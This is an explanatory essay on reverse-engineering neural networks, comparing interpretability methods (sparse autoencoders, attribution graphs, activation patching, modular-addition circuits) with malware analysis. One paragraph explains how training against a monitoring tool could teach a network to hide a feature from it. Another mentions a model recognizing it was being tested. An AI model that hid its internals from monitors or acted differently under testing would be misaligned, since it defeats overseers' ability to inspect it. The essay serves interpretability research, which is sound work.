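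The 57% figure comes from a collection of words chosen for their ambiguity, so it probably overstates the problem in ordinary text. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard measure of polysemanticity in GPT-2, they reclassified only 6.5% to 10.4% of the flagged neurons, depending on the layers included. They describe the correction as conservative. Shared words also can't explain a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both lipstick and boars.

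In a similar case, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, listed the 30% of GPT-2's neurons most active on positive film reviews and the 30% most active on negative ones. The lists overlapped by more than 60%, about twice what random selection would give. But both kinds of review are about films and use much of the same vocabulary, so many of the shared neurons may represent something the reviews have in common.

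Haider's team also found that different concepts tend to activate the same neuron to different degrees. By intervening only within the range typical of one concept, the researchers could suppress that concept with less damage to others than if they switched off the whole neuron. A neuron that is moderately active for one concept and highly active for another could be representing two features, or one feature that varies in strength, such as how favorable a review is.

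### Neurons without a fixed order

Even a network with no polysemantic neurons would have an arbitrary layout. Suppose W₁ contains the weights leading into a hidden layer, W₂ contains those leading out, and σ is the activation function. Let P be a table of zeros and ones that puts the hidden neurons in a new order. Then:

W₂ Pᵀ σ(P W₁ x) = W₂ σ(W₁ x)

The activation function acts on each neuron separately, so the reordering can happen before or after it with the same result. Pᵀ then restores the original order. In the first nine-number network, this means swapping h₁ and h₂ together with all their weights. Two neurons have two possible orders, but each block of the smallest GPT-2 has a hidden layer of 3,072 neurons. The number of possible orders for one of these layers has more than 9,000 digits.

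The freedom to order neurons differently, like the order of functions in a program file, does little to hide what a single network computes. But it stops researchers from reusing one network's neuron labels on another. Dreyer's lipstick-and-boar neuron is number 1929, but researchers have no reason to expect neuron 1929 to respond to lipstick or boars in another ResNet50 trained from different random weights. Virtualization obfuscators cause the same problem by choosing new byte values for each protected file. A network's owner can also reorder its neurons on purpose, and the result looks no different from an order that training produced.

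### Layers without preferred axes

In layers without an activation function, even the division into separate values is arbitrary. An activation function such as max(0, …) acts on each value separately, so rotating the activations before applying it would change the result. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. Someone could multiply every embedding by a random invertible matrix and build the inverse into the weights that follow. The network would give the same outputs, but each number in an embedding would now be a mixture of the old ones.

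The pentagon has this freedom too. Only the angles between its directions affect the output, so the network would work equally well if all five turned together by 10°. We can therefore usefully ask what a direction means, but not what either of the two hidden numbers means on its own. Elhage's team says that a layer has a "privileged basis" if something in the architecture makes its axes special, and usually uses "neuron" only for those axes.

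A rotation can also produce polysemantic responses without superposition. Shi and colleagues describe two features that start on separate neurons. If both directions turn by 45°, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and don't interfere. A researcher who finds the right axes can rotate the directions back and fully recover both features, whereas in the pentagon some combinations of features can be impossible to separate.

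### Features spread over several neurons

A single feature can also be spread across several neurons. In the first nine-number network, h₂ detects "both inputs are on" and has an outgoing weight of −2. Suppose we replace it with two identical copies, each with an outgoing weight of −1. The network's outputs stay the same. But switching off one copy raises the output for (1, 1) from 0 to 1, whereas switching off the original h₂ would have raised it to 2. A researcher who tests one neuron at a time may therefore underestimate how important the feature is.

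Training can lead a network to spread a computation across many neurons. Dropout, a common technique, switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, which penalizes the network for depending too heavily on any one of them.

The choice of loss can have a similar effect. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who trained a network with 50 neurons to apply max(0, x) separately to each of 100 features. With squared error as the loss, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. When the researchers used the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, the network handled all 100, with smaller errors spread more evenly. It used five to seven neurons for each feature and reused each neuron across 10 to 12 features.

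A label for one of these neurons would be almost useless, because it takes the combination of active neurons to identify a feature. The researchers checked this by moving the activation pattern for one feature onto the neurons used by another. In every pair they tested, the network's output then changed to the second feature.

An earlier experiment seemed to show that training on squared error was enough to make a network compute more features than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that the task included a simple mixing of the features, and that the network's advantage disappeared when they removed this mixing. So a network that stores features in shared dimensions won't necessarily learn to compute with them in shared neurons.

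### Did anyone choose this structure?

People choose the data, the architecture and the loss, and these choices affect how readable the network is. Changing the exponent on the error in the loss turned a network that ignored half its features into one that spread each feature over several neurons. Liu's team could adjust the amount of superposition in its toy models with weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks the weights during training. Strong decay left most features unrepresented, and weakening it let the models represent many more, in directions that overlapped. A developer who adjusts weight decay to improve performance may make the network harder to read without considering readability.

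Opacity can be a foreseeable result of these decisions and still be incidental. Most developers now know that training will produce a network they can't easily read. They accept this as a drawback, whereas a malware author makes code hard to read on purpose.

Training also differs from an obfuscator in that it can produce a readable arrangement when one has lower loss. On dense data, Elhage's networks kept their features at right angles. When the team made one feature of the pentagon more frequent, the other directions moved away from it. When the team made it rare enough, the network stopped representing it and arranged the remaining four in two opposite pairs. In each case, the arrangement depended on the errors the network would make. An obfuscator would add its opaque predicates regardless of the data the program processed.

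Training therefore resembles an optimizing compiler, which also makes changes because they are useful, whether or not the result is readable. SAILR could undo a compiler's changes because engineers had written each transformation. But for a network, engineers write only the loss and a procedure for reducing it, so there is no similar list of transformations to reverse.

Not every detail of a trained network is there because it is useful. Training keeps many chance collisions, in which unrelated features share a neuron, because they don't hurt performance. The order of the neurons is left over from the random starting weights.

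This assumes that the loss doesn't depend on whether someone can read the network. Suppose developers penalized a network whenever a monitoring tool detected a certain feature in its activations. Training could then reduce the loss by representing that feature in a way the tool doesn't detect, even if the developers only wanted to remove the feature. Ordinary training to predict text or classify images contains no such penalty.

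Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network with superposition roughly simulates a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) similarly describes polysemantic networks as compressed versions of larger ones. Unlike the readable program that a malware packer starts from, the larger network is hypothetical, so researchers have nothing to compare a reconstruction with. They have to estimate its features from the smaller network's activations, usually by assuming that only a few are active at once.

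## How researchers observe and alter a running network

A malware analyst who runs a sample may learn nothing because the program detected a debugger and stopped. Neural networks are much easier to observe. Researchers can record every activation, and the same weights and input give the same activations each time, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. They can pause the calculation, overwrite any number and let the rest continue. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that closed, deterministic systems that people built themselves should be easier to understand than living organisms.

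The harder part is deciding which of the recorded numbers matter and what they represent.

### Activation patching on a pair of sentences

Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The answer alone doesn't show whether the model first worked out that Dallas is in Texas or had memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

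Activation patching uses a second sentence that differs in one word, here "Oakland" instead of "Dallas":

1. Run the Oakland sentence, whose correct answer is Sacramento, and save the activations.
2. Run the Dallas sentence, but overwrite the activations at one layer and one token with the saved ones.
3. Let the later layers finish, and measure how far the prediction moves from "Austin" towards "Sacramento".
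4. Repeat this for other layers and tokens.

A language model keeps a list of activations for each token. Its attention layers copy information between tokens, and its MLP layers, which contain the neurons, process one token at a time. Patching the city's token before the first layer has the same effect as changing the word, and patching the final token after the last layer pastes in the other answer. Patching the places in between is more informative, because if the answer changes, the model was carrying relevant information there.

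But this doesn't show what information the patch transferred, which might have been "Oakland", "California" or "Sacramento". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made a narrower swap. They identified groups of features that seemed to represent Texas in the Dallas sentence and California in the other. When they suppressed the Texas group and activated the California group while the model processed the Dallas sentence, it answered "Sacramento". A model that relied only on a memorized link from Dallas to Austin should have kept answering "Austin". The team also found signs of such a shortcut operating alongside the two-step route.

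Patching can also create combinations of activations that no input would produce. In the first nine-number network, replacing h₂ on the input (1, 1) with its value from (1, 0) raises the output from 0 to 2, although the unpatched network never outputs more than 1. A large effect shows that h₂ matters, but the size of the effect can be misleading.

### Sparse autoencoders

To swap Texas for California, researchers first have to find the activations that represent each state. Superposition makes this difficult because the features overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them by writing each list of activations, x, as a sum:

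x ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction from a large dictionary, fᵢ is the strength of that direction on this input, and b is a list of constants. The dictionary usually has many more directions than x has numbers, but nearly all the strengths are zero for any one x. The autoencoder calculates them with its own weights:

f = max(0, Wx + c)

Training adjusts W, c, b and the dictionary to minimize the following quantity, averaged over many recorded activations:

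‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, b + Σ fᵢdᵢ. The first term is the squared error, and the second is a penalty that favors using few features. A larger λ gives sparser but less accurate descriptions. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, so they label the directions after training.

The penalty can make an autoencoder pick the wrong features in a case like the pentagon from the previous section, where the same activations can come from features 1 and 3 at full strength or from feature 2 at 0.618. An autoencoder that has found all five directions can reconstruct the activations exactly either way, but the penalty is 2λ for features 1 and 3 and 0.618λ for feature 2. Training therefore pushes it to use feature 2, even on inputs where features 1 and 3 were present. This choice is usually right if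 features rarely occur together.

### The unexplained remainder and feature splitting

The reconstruction always misses part of the computation, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) call "dark matter" in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a related type of dictionary, described below, with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On average, 235 features were active per token, and the normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%. For a small 18-layer model, a dictionary of 10 million features had an error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token.

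A larger dictionary captures more of the computation, but its features can become too specific, a problem known as feature splitting. Ameisen's team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features became narrower as the dictionary grew.

Feature absorption is a related problem in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. A dictionary might then contain a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. The researchers dealt with splitting by grouping related features by hand, which takes a lot of work and probably loses information. They think a dictionary with several levels of generality would be a better solution.

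### When an autoencoder can recover the true features

Even a perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a simplified autoencoder without a sparsity penalty. One example has three features in two dimensions. The first has a dimension to itself, while the other two point in opposite directions along the other dimension.

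| Feature | True value | Recovered value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 |

The second and third features partly cancel, so the activations are 0.5 and 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2. The autoencoder reproduces both activations exactly, but it represents the second feature, the strongest, as weaker than the first and misses the third. A better autoencoder couldn't fix this from the activations alone, because they would be the same whenever the second feature exceeds the third by 0.2.

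Cui's team proved that recovery becomes exact when features are so sparse that two are almost never active together. For less sparse data, they propose giving less weight to activations that mix the most features. They report that this made the learned features easier to interpret, although it can't restore information that has canceled out.

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) shows that a feature can mix concepts even when their true directions are at right angles. Suppose three concepts are active on average, each with a direction of length 1, and the autoencoder can use only two features at a time. If every feature represents a single concept, the average squared error is at least 1, because on average at least one active concept is left out. But if two of the concepts always appear together, one feature can represent both,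 and two features are enough to reconstruct the input perfectly.

Training rewards an autoencoder for merging concepts that often occur together. When researchers used artificial data with 20 known concepts and pushed autoencoders towards features that each represented one concept, they had to accept either more active features or a larger error.

Both analyses are simplified, but in each, recovering the true features depends on how often they occur together. Nobody knows that frequency in advance for a real language model.

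### Attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't show how the model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin". In March 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs, which trace the features that contributed to a particular answer.

The method uses transcoders instead of ordinary autoencoders, which reconstruct their own input. A transcoder takes the activations entering an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, again as a sum of a few dictionary directions. Ameisen's team used a cross-layer version, in which a feature can contribute to the output of its own MLP layer and every later one. The transcoder's features then stand in for the model's neurons.

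For a given prompt, the researchers also add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real one, and they fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, at their values from the original run. One feature's influence on another is then its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1 to that feature's input. The sum of all such contributions determines whether "say Austin" becomes active, so the researchers can trace the answer back to the features that contributed to it.

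The full graph can have millions of connections, even for a short prompt. With the team's usual settings, an automatic procedure removes about 90% of the nodes and lowers the explained share of behavior by about 20%. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones. In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "say Austin".

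Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though other people might set a different standard for insight. They describe their published examples as success cases that capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The method fails on some prompts because too little of the computation passes through known features. In one example, a user disguises a request for a password-searching macro with misspellings and random capitals. The model refuses, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words are error nodes, so researchers can't tell from the graph what led to the refusal.

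### Explaining attention, and graphs made of neurons

Other failures come from fixing the attention patterns. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph shows only that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", not why the model attended to that word.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) filled this gap four months later. An attention layer has many heads, each of which scores how strongly one token should attend to another. Before normalization, the score is a sum of products of activations at the two tokens, so the researchers could split it into contributions from pairs of features. In the Sally example, the important heads detect names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers kept those heads from detecting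 the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", the model predicted other aunts' names.

The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to get this result. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later one compensates. Disabling one head at a time could therefore make each seem unimportant.

Researchers have since changed what the graphs are made of and what they explain. *ADAG* (2026) builds them from the model's own neurons and automates the grouping and labeling that Ameisen's team did by hand. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces what raises a model's internal score for a chosen concept instead of what makes it produce a particular word. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to an image generator, where each graph explains a single feature at one step of generating the image.

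Many neurons are polysemantic, so using them may seem odd. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons on their measures. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found a mixed result on 30 prompts when it compared neuron and transcoder graphs with the same number of active units. One family of transcoders scored higher than neurons over the range researchers normally use, while another did not. If neurons are often good enough, researchers could avoid training a dictionary and the errors it introduces.

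An accurate graph may apply only to the prompt it was made for. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) studied how three language models complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The circuit, or set of cooperating components, that performs this task changed with the form of the sentence, although the variants fell into a small number of groups. Interpretability researchers have often looked for a single circuit for this task.

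### Checking an explanation without an original

A malware analyst can repair an unpacked program so that it starts, run it alongside the packed version and compare their behavior. The comparison doesn't test code that neither run reaches, but the unpacked program contains the instructions the processor executed.

A dictionary of features is only an approximation, and researchers have no earlier version of the network to compare it with. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that it is therefore meaningful to ask how well an explanation fits. In practice, researchers use several indirect tests.

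The most direct way to test a reconstruction of a network's activations is to substitute it for the real ones. Researchers then let the model continue and measure how much its loss rises, or how often its prediction changes. Ameisen's team replaced every MLP layer in an 18-layer model with transcoder features, and the most likely next token stayed the same on about 50% of test prompts. The team had chosen prompts that the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the match would probably be better on ordinary text. Small errors in early layers also grow as they pass through later ones.

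Adding the error nodes makes the outputs match exactly, but Shi and colleagues point out that this is only because the nodes supply whatever the transcoder missed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match holds only for the prompt from which the researchers calculated the errors. The match is therefore not evidence that the explanation is right.

A better measure is the share of influence that passes through features instead of error nodes. The replacement score counts only paths from the prompt to the answer that avoid error nodes, while the completeness score gives partial credit to paths that include some. For one example prompt, a cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for separate transcoders at each layer. Their completeness scores were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78.

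*Circuit-Diff* (2026) tested these scores by changing a single fact in a model, so that the difference was known, and then analyzing the edited model with a transcoder trained on the original. On prompts about the changed fact, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 across trials, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about nearby facts. A researcher who looked only at completeness could easily have missed that the transcoder no longer fitted the model.

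Researchers alter the real model to test whether a graph correctly predicts the effects. Ameisen and colleagues switched off individual features and measured the effect on later ones. The graph's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the results, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. However, the predictions were much less accurate many layers after the change. The tests in the team's case studies were also fairly lenient, because the researchers usually altered whole groups of features and chose the layer where the effect was largest.

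A study of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows how an intervention can support an explanation without confirming every detail. For 36 + 59, a graph of the model's computation suggests that it calculates the approximate size of the sum and its last digit along separate paths. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still correct, and 9 + 9 ends in 8, as if the model had used the remaining 9 twice. Suppressing the features for a final 9 should then have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

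Addition also let the team check its labels, since they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when each feature was active. Some labels that had seemed right on ordinary text were wrong. For example, the researchers had thought one feature was for any sum that ends in 5, but it was for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Most concepts have no complete list of cases, so similar mistakes are harder to find.

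Researchers know the true features only in artificial settings, such as the data Mencattini's team generated. The team used its theory to work out how a good measure of mixed features should behave, then tested existing measures on autoencoders for real language models. No widely used measure clearly passed. A popular method in which a language model writes and scores the labels did worse than much simpler methods.

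These tests can expose a bad explanation, but passing them doesn't show that an explanation is correct. A transcoder could reproduce every activation in its training data and still calculate them differently from the model. For instance, the cross-layer version can replace a chain of "Copenhagen" features in successive layers with a single early feature. This makes the graph easier to read, but misleading if the model used the chain.

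### The dispute over full reverse engineering

Interpretability researchers have only partial explanations and imperfect tests, and they disagree about what to aim for. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind argued for moving away from full reverse engineering. The team recommends choosing problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measuring progress on proxy tasks, which are practical tests that stand in for those problems. It also recommends trying simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing complex ones only if those fail.

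The main example in Nanda (2025), *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, is Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could recognize when it was being tested. Steering, or adding a chosen direction to the activations during a run, worked better than more complex methods. Nanda also thinks incomplete knowledge can be useful. Wiblin summarizes Nanda's view as a hope that identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, combined with other safety techniques, would be enough to get by.

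Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to find out why a model behaves strangely. He also thinks the field is making progress, because researchers keep finding simpler circuits that pass strict tests. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* adds that full understanding might guarantee, for example, that a model is honestly reporting its beliefs. It also expresses doubt that the pragmatic approach could change the overall outlook for safety as much.

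A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* objects that no person could hold a complete explanation of an AI system in mind, because the world is very detailed and AI systems absorb much of that detail. A defender could reply that nobody holds all of a large program in mind either, and that being able to answer any particular question, given time, is enough. But programmers can usually study one function without knowing the rest of the program, and it is unclear how far researchers can do the same with parts of a trained network.

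Critics of the pragmatic approach worry about its incentives. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if researchers judge interpretability by its results on practical tasks, it has to compete with methods that never look inside the model and need fewer resources. Researchers would then keep work that improves a score, whether or not it explains anything. The paper criticizes, among other things, natural language autoencoders, a 2026 method in which a language model describes activations in words, because the description may include thoughts the model never had.

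*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* agrees with Nanda's team that research needs to be grounded in real behavior and data, but finds both approaches incomplete.

The results so far fit the pragmatic view better for the large models now in use. Anthropic's graphs were informative on about a quarter of prompts, and even then covered only part of the computation. Yet the Texas swap shows that a partial explanation can correctly predict the effect of a change, which comparing inputs and outputs alone would not have revealed. Gao's evidence includes circuits from the weight-sparse transformers described earlier, so full understanding is more plausible for models designed to be readable than for models trained in the usual way.

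## What an analyst gains from knowing that someone designed the code

A malware analyst rarely sees a program's source code but knows that somebody wrote it. This helps in three ways. A readable version existed before an obfuscator transformed it, so the analyst knows there is something to look for. The obfuscator is also a program, and it tends to leave the same marks on every file it processes. And the author had a purpose, which may let the analyst guess how the code is organized before reading much of it.

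A virtualization obfuscator replaces a program's original instructions with bytecode translated from them, so some short program must do the same job as the obfuscated one. This gives the analyst a reason to keep simplifying and a rough idea of when to stop.

The shared marks save work from one file to the next, as Rolles's one-time study of VMProtect's handlers did. Malware authors who write their own packers remove this advantage. They have a harder time hiding the program's purpose, since it eventually has to encrypt files, contact a server or do whatever else it was written to do.

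### Thinking as the programmer did

Itay Yona, the reverse engineer behind the Photoshop example, relies heavily on the programmer's purpose. In *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda records Yona's advice to think like the person who wrote the program. This means thinking about C functions and classes instead of registers, because the compiler adds many details that the programmer never considered. The analyst asks how a behavior could reasonably be implemented, and which of those ways this programmer probably chose.

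According to Yona, beginners often try to follow every value through memory, while experts make educated guesses and look closely only at the parts that matter. For example, a program that opens compressed images needs a lot of floating-point multiplication (arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts) to decompress them, which is unusual in other code. If the code that reads image files calls a block full of these instructions, the block is very likely the decompressor, and the analyst can label it without following every value.

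Yona has no general recipe for code that somebody has encrypted or padded with distractions. He recommends assuming that a shortcut exists and looking for it. He reasons that if the computer can run the program, a person should be able to understand it. Encrypted code, for example, has to be decrypted before it can run.

This argument is weaker than it seems, because a processor only needs the next instruction and runs a trained network as easily as any other program. A better reason to expect a shortcut is that a person with limited time and memory had to understand the code well enough to write and fix it. Training doesn't require anyone to understand the resulting network that well.

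### A network built by hand

A puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street shows how much a designer's purpose can reveal, even when the code is a neural network. The firm published a complete network, including its weights, and asked people to work out what it did. The network took text and returned 0 for almost every input, including the sample "vegetable dog". Jane Street later described how one solver, a university student named Alex, solved it.

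Alex saw immediately that nobody had trained the network, because all its weights were whole numbers. He began with the last two layers, as the puzzle suggested. They compared 16 bytes, calculated by the rest of the network, with 16 fixed bytes stored in the biases. If d is the difference between a calculated byte and the corresponding fixed one, the layers compute:

```
max(0, d − 1) − 2·max(0, d) + max(0, d + 1)
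```

This equals 1 when d is 0, and 0 for every other whole number. For d = 2, for example, it is 1 − 4 + 3 = 0. The last neuron adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so its output is positive only if every byte matches. Alex now had to find an input that would produce the 16 fixed bytes.

The rest of the network had about 2,500 layers of weights. Alex spent hours tracing connections by hand but made no progress, so Alex converted the network into a system of equations and inequalities and ran an automatic solver on it, which did not finish.

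He then simplified the network. In about 1,500 of the layers, 80% of the neurons only copied a value from the previous layer, so he could remove them. He merged neurons with identical inputs and skipped the max(0, …) rule wherever a value could never be negative. This reduced the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish.

Next he calculated the range of values each node could take. Many could only be 0 or 1, which let him restate the problem in true-or-false variables for a different kind of solver. The solver reduced 200,000 variables to 20,000 after a day and then made no further progress.

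At this point Alex asked how someone would build a puzzle like this, which had to be both solvable and interesting. A solver could probably have handled random weights, so the designer must have chosen a function that is hard to run backwards. Hash functions, the standard example, turn a text of any length into a short string of bytes, and finding a text that gives a particular string is meant to be impractical.

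The network's structure fitted this idea. A plot of the layer widths showed a 48-layer pattern repeated exactly 32 times. Alex asked ChatGPT which common hash functions use 32 blocks of computation, and the answer was nearly all of them. To find the right one, he entered text into the network, calculated several hashes of the same text with ordinary software, and compared them with the values reaching the second-to-last layer. Only the MD5 hash matched.

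Alex's guess about the designer gave him a hypothesis, which he confirmed by running the network. The same test would have worked on a trained network, but he would have had much less reason to try it.

Thinking about the designer also misled him. Alex noticed that the network gave the wrong hash for inputs longer than 32 characters, and suspected that the designer had left the error as a clue. He spent two days matching neurons to the variables in MD5 and traced the problem to the first seven layers, which stored the input's length incorrectly. A length of 384 bits should have become the bytes 128 and 1, since 128 + 1 × 256 = 384, but the network put 384 in a single position. When he wrote to Jane Street, he learned that the bug was an accident.

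The intended solution was to guess. The puzzle's creator had left hints that the input was two lowercase English words separated by a space. Alex had already tried pairs from a list of the 10,000 most popular words, and a longer list finally gave him the answer. (Jane Street has since published a puzzle about a network with its layers out of order.)

### A network that learned to add

MD5 uses modular addition, in which numbers wrap around after a fixed maximum, as hours do on a clock. Jane Street's designers therefore had to build this operation out of neurons. They used a parallel carry adder, a standard design for adding binary numbers, which took about 20 layers.

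In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny relative of today's language models, to add numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, 100 + 20 is 7, because 120 − 113 = 7. Training produced a method very different from the `(a + b) % 113` that a programmer would write.

The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorized these examples. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to answer nearly all the other pairs correctly. This delayed improvement is known as grokking.

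The researchers knew the task, the data and the architecture, but still had to discover the method. According to their analysis, the network places each number on a circle and represents it by a cosine and a sine. The angle for a number a is wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network then combines the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry:

```
cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
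sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)
```

For each possible answer c, it computes a score:

```
cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)
```

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is zero or another multiple of 113, so the correct answer always gets the highest score. The circle handles the wrapping because 113 steps around it lead back to the starting point.

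One frequency would be enough in theory, but some wrong answers would then score almost as high as the right one. The network in the study relied on five, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The next table shows the scores for 100 + 20, assuming all five count equally, which is only roughly true of the real network.

| Possible answer | Frequency 14 alone | All five frequencies |
|---|---|---|
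| 7 (correct) | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 0.998 | 1.40 |

With frequency 14, adding one to a number moves it 14/113 of the way around the circle. Eight steps make 112/113 of a turn, so 7 and 15 land at almost the same point, but the other frequencies separate them.

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by altering the network's outputs. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. The five frequencies explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores for possible answers.

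Few programmers would choose this method, so an analyst who expected a programmer's solution would probably have looked for the wrong structure. Knowing that the task was cyclic helped more, because a Fourier transform, the standard tool for splitting a pattern into waves, made most of the weights' structure visible.

### Disputes about the same small network

Researchers have continued to argue about how these networks add. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong's team described two methods, summarized in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025). In the "Clock", the method above, the network adds the two angles. In the "Pizza", it averages the two points on the circle, and later layers compute the answer from that average. Zhong's team found that training settings could determine which method appeared, and that one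 network could contain both.

McCracken's team argues that both are versions of a single procedure resembling the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Similarly, each frequency in the network narrows the answer to a group of candidates. Frequency 14 favors 7, 15 and others about eight apart, and the remaining frequencies rule out the wrong candidates.

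In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues concluded in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. They examined trained networks that Zhong's team had published, including one that supposedly used the Clock. Its first layer of neurons arranged the pairs of inputs in the same disc-shaped pattern as the Pizza network's. Their proof assumes that each first-layer neuron adds a wave that depends on a to another that depends on b, an assumption their measurements support.

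*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the original explanation to other mathematical operations, including rearrangements of a list. But McCracken and colleagues report that another team later found a different mechanism in networks trained on rearrangements under identical conditions.

All these accounts of modular addition involve waves at particular frequencies. They still disagree, mainly about how the network combines the waves, even though it has only one layer, performs a task that anyone can state in a line, and has been open to inspection for years. Alex could settle his question about the bug by writing to its designers. Nobody designed the addition network, so researchers have to settle their disagreement by measurement.

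### A chosen rule and a learned structure

A person can also choose the rule that a network has to learn without choosing how the network carries it out. In 2023, the researcher Stephen Casper trained an image classifier on handwritten digits that he had sorted into two classes by a secret rule, and challenged others to find the rule. He told them that it was simple and that the network followed it on 95.58% of test images, and he gave them a picture of a handwritten 1 as a clue.

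The solvers examined a layer of 200 neurons and found that the activations formed a V, with one class at the corner and the other along the two arms. Images at the end of one arm looked like the clue. They eventually tried the clue's negative, with light and dark swapped, and it fitted the other arm perfectly. The rule put an image in one class if it strongly resembled either the clue or its negative, and in the other class if it resembled neither. Casper confirmed the solution.

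The solvers could write this rule as a single comparison, which multiplies each pixel of the image by the corresponding pixel of the clue minus one half, adds up the results, and checks whether the total lies between two limits. Casper chose the rule, but training produced a network with 48 neurons that detected the clue, 31 that detected its negative, and 121 that did nothing useful.

Because the solvers knew the rule was simple, they knew what kind of answer to look for, much as in Alex's puzzle. But their answer describes Casper's rule better than the network. It agreed with the network on 96.2% of images. An exact account would also have to explain the remaining 3.8%, including the network's mistakes, and the solvers had no assurance that those would be simple.

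### Data and objective in place of a designer

Researchers studying a trained network can't ask what a designer wanted, but they can ask what training would favor. For modular addition, they can now predict part of the answer. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives the waves from the training data without assuming that the network would use them.

If the first number is 5, the answer is always 5 more than the second number, apart from wrapping, so the two are related by a shift. Shifting a wave changes its starting point but not its frequency. Wang's team showed that, if the weights start small, this makes each frequency grow or shrink almost independently early in training. The team applied the same reasoning to another operation, XOR, and observed the frequency it had predicted.

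This comes closer to predicting a network's structure than to explaining it afterwards, but it covers only two-layer networks and simple operations, and it doesn't determine which frequencies a particular network will use. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that frequencies compete within each neuron, and that the one that is strongest and best aligned in the random starting weights usually dominates. An analyst who knew only the data, objective and architecture could therefore expect waves but would have to inspect the weights to find frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

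The training settings also matter. Wang and colleagues trained networks on data in which 10% of the labels were random, and varied only the weight decay:

| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Memorized all the training examples, including the random labels, but failed on new ones |
| 0.0001 | Answered nearly everything correctly and also memorized the random labels |
| 0.0005 | Learned addition and ignored the random labels |
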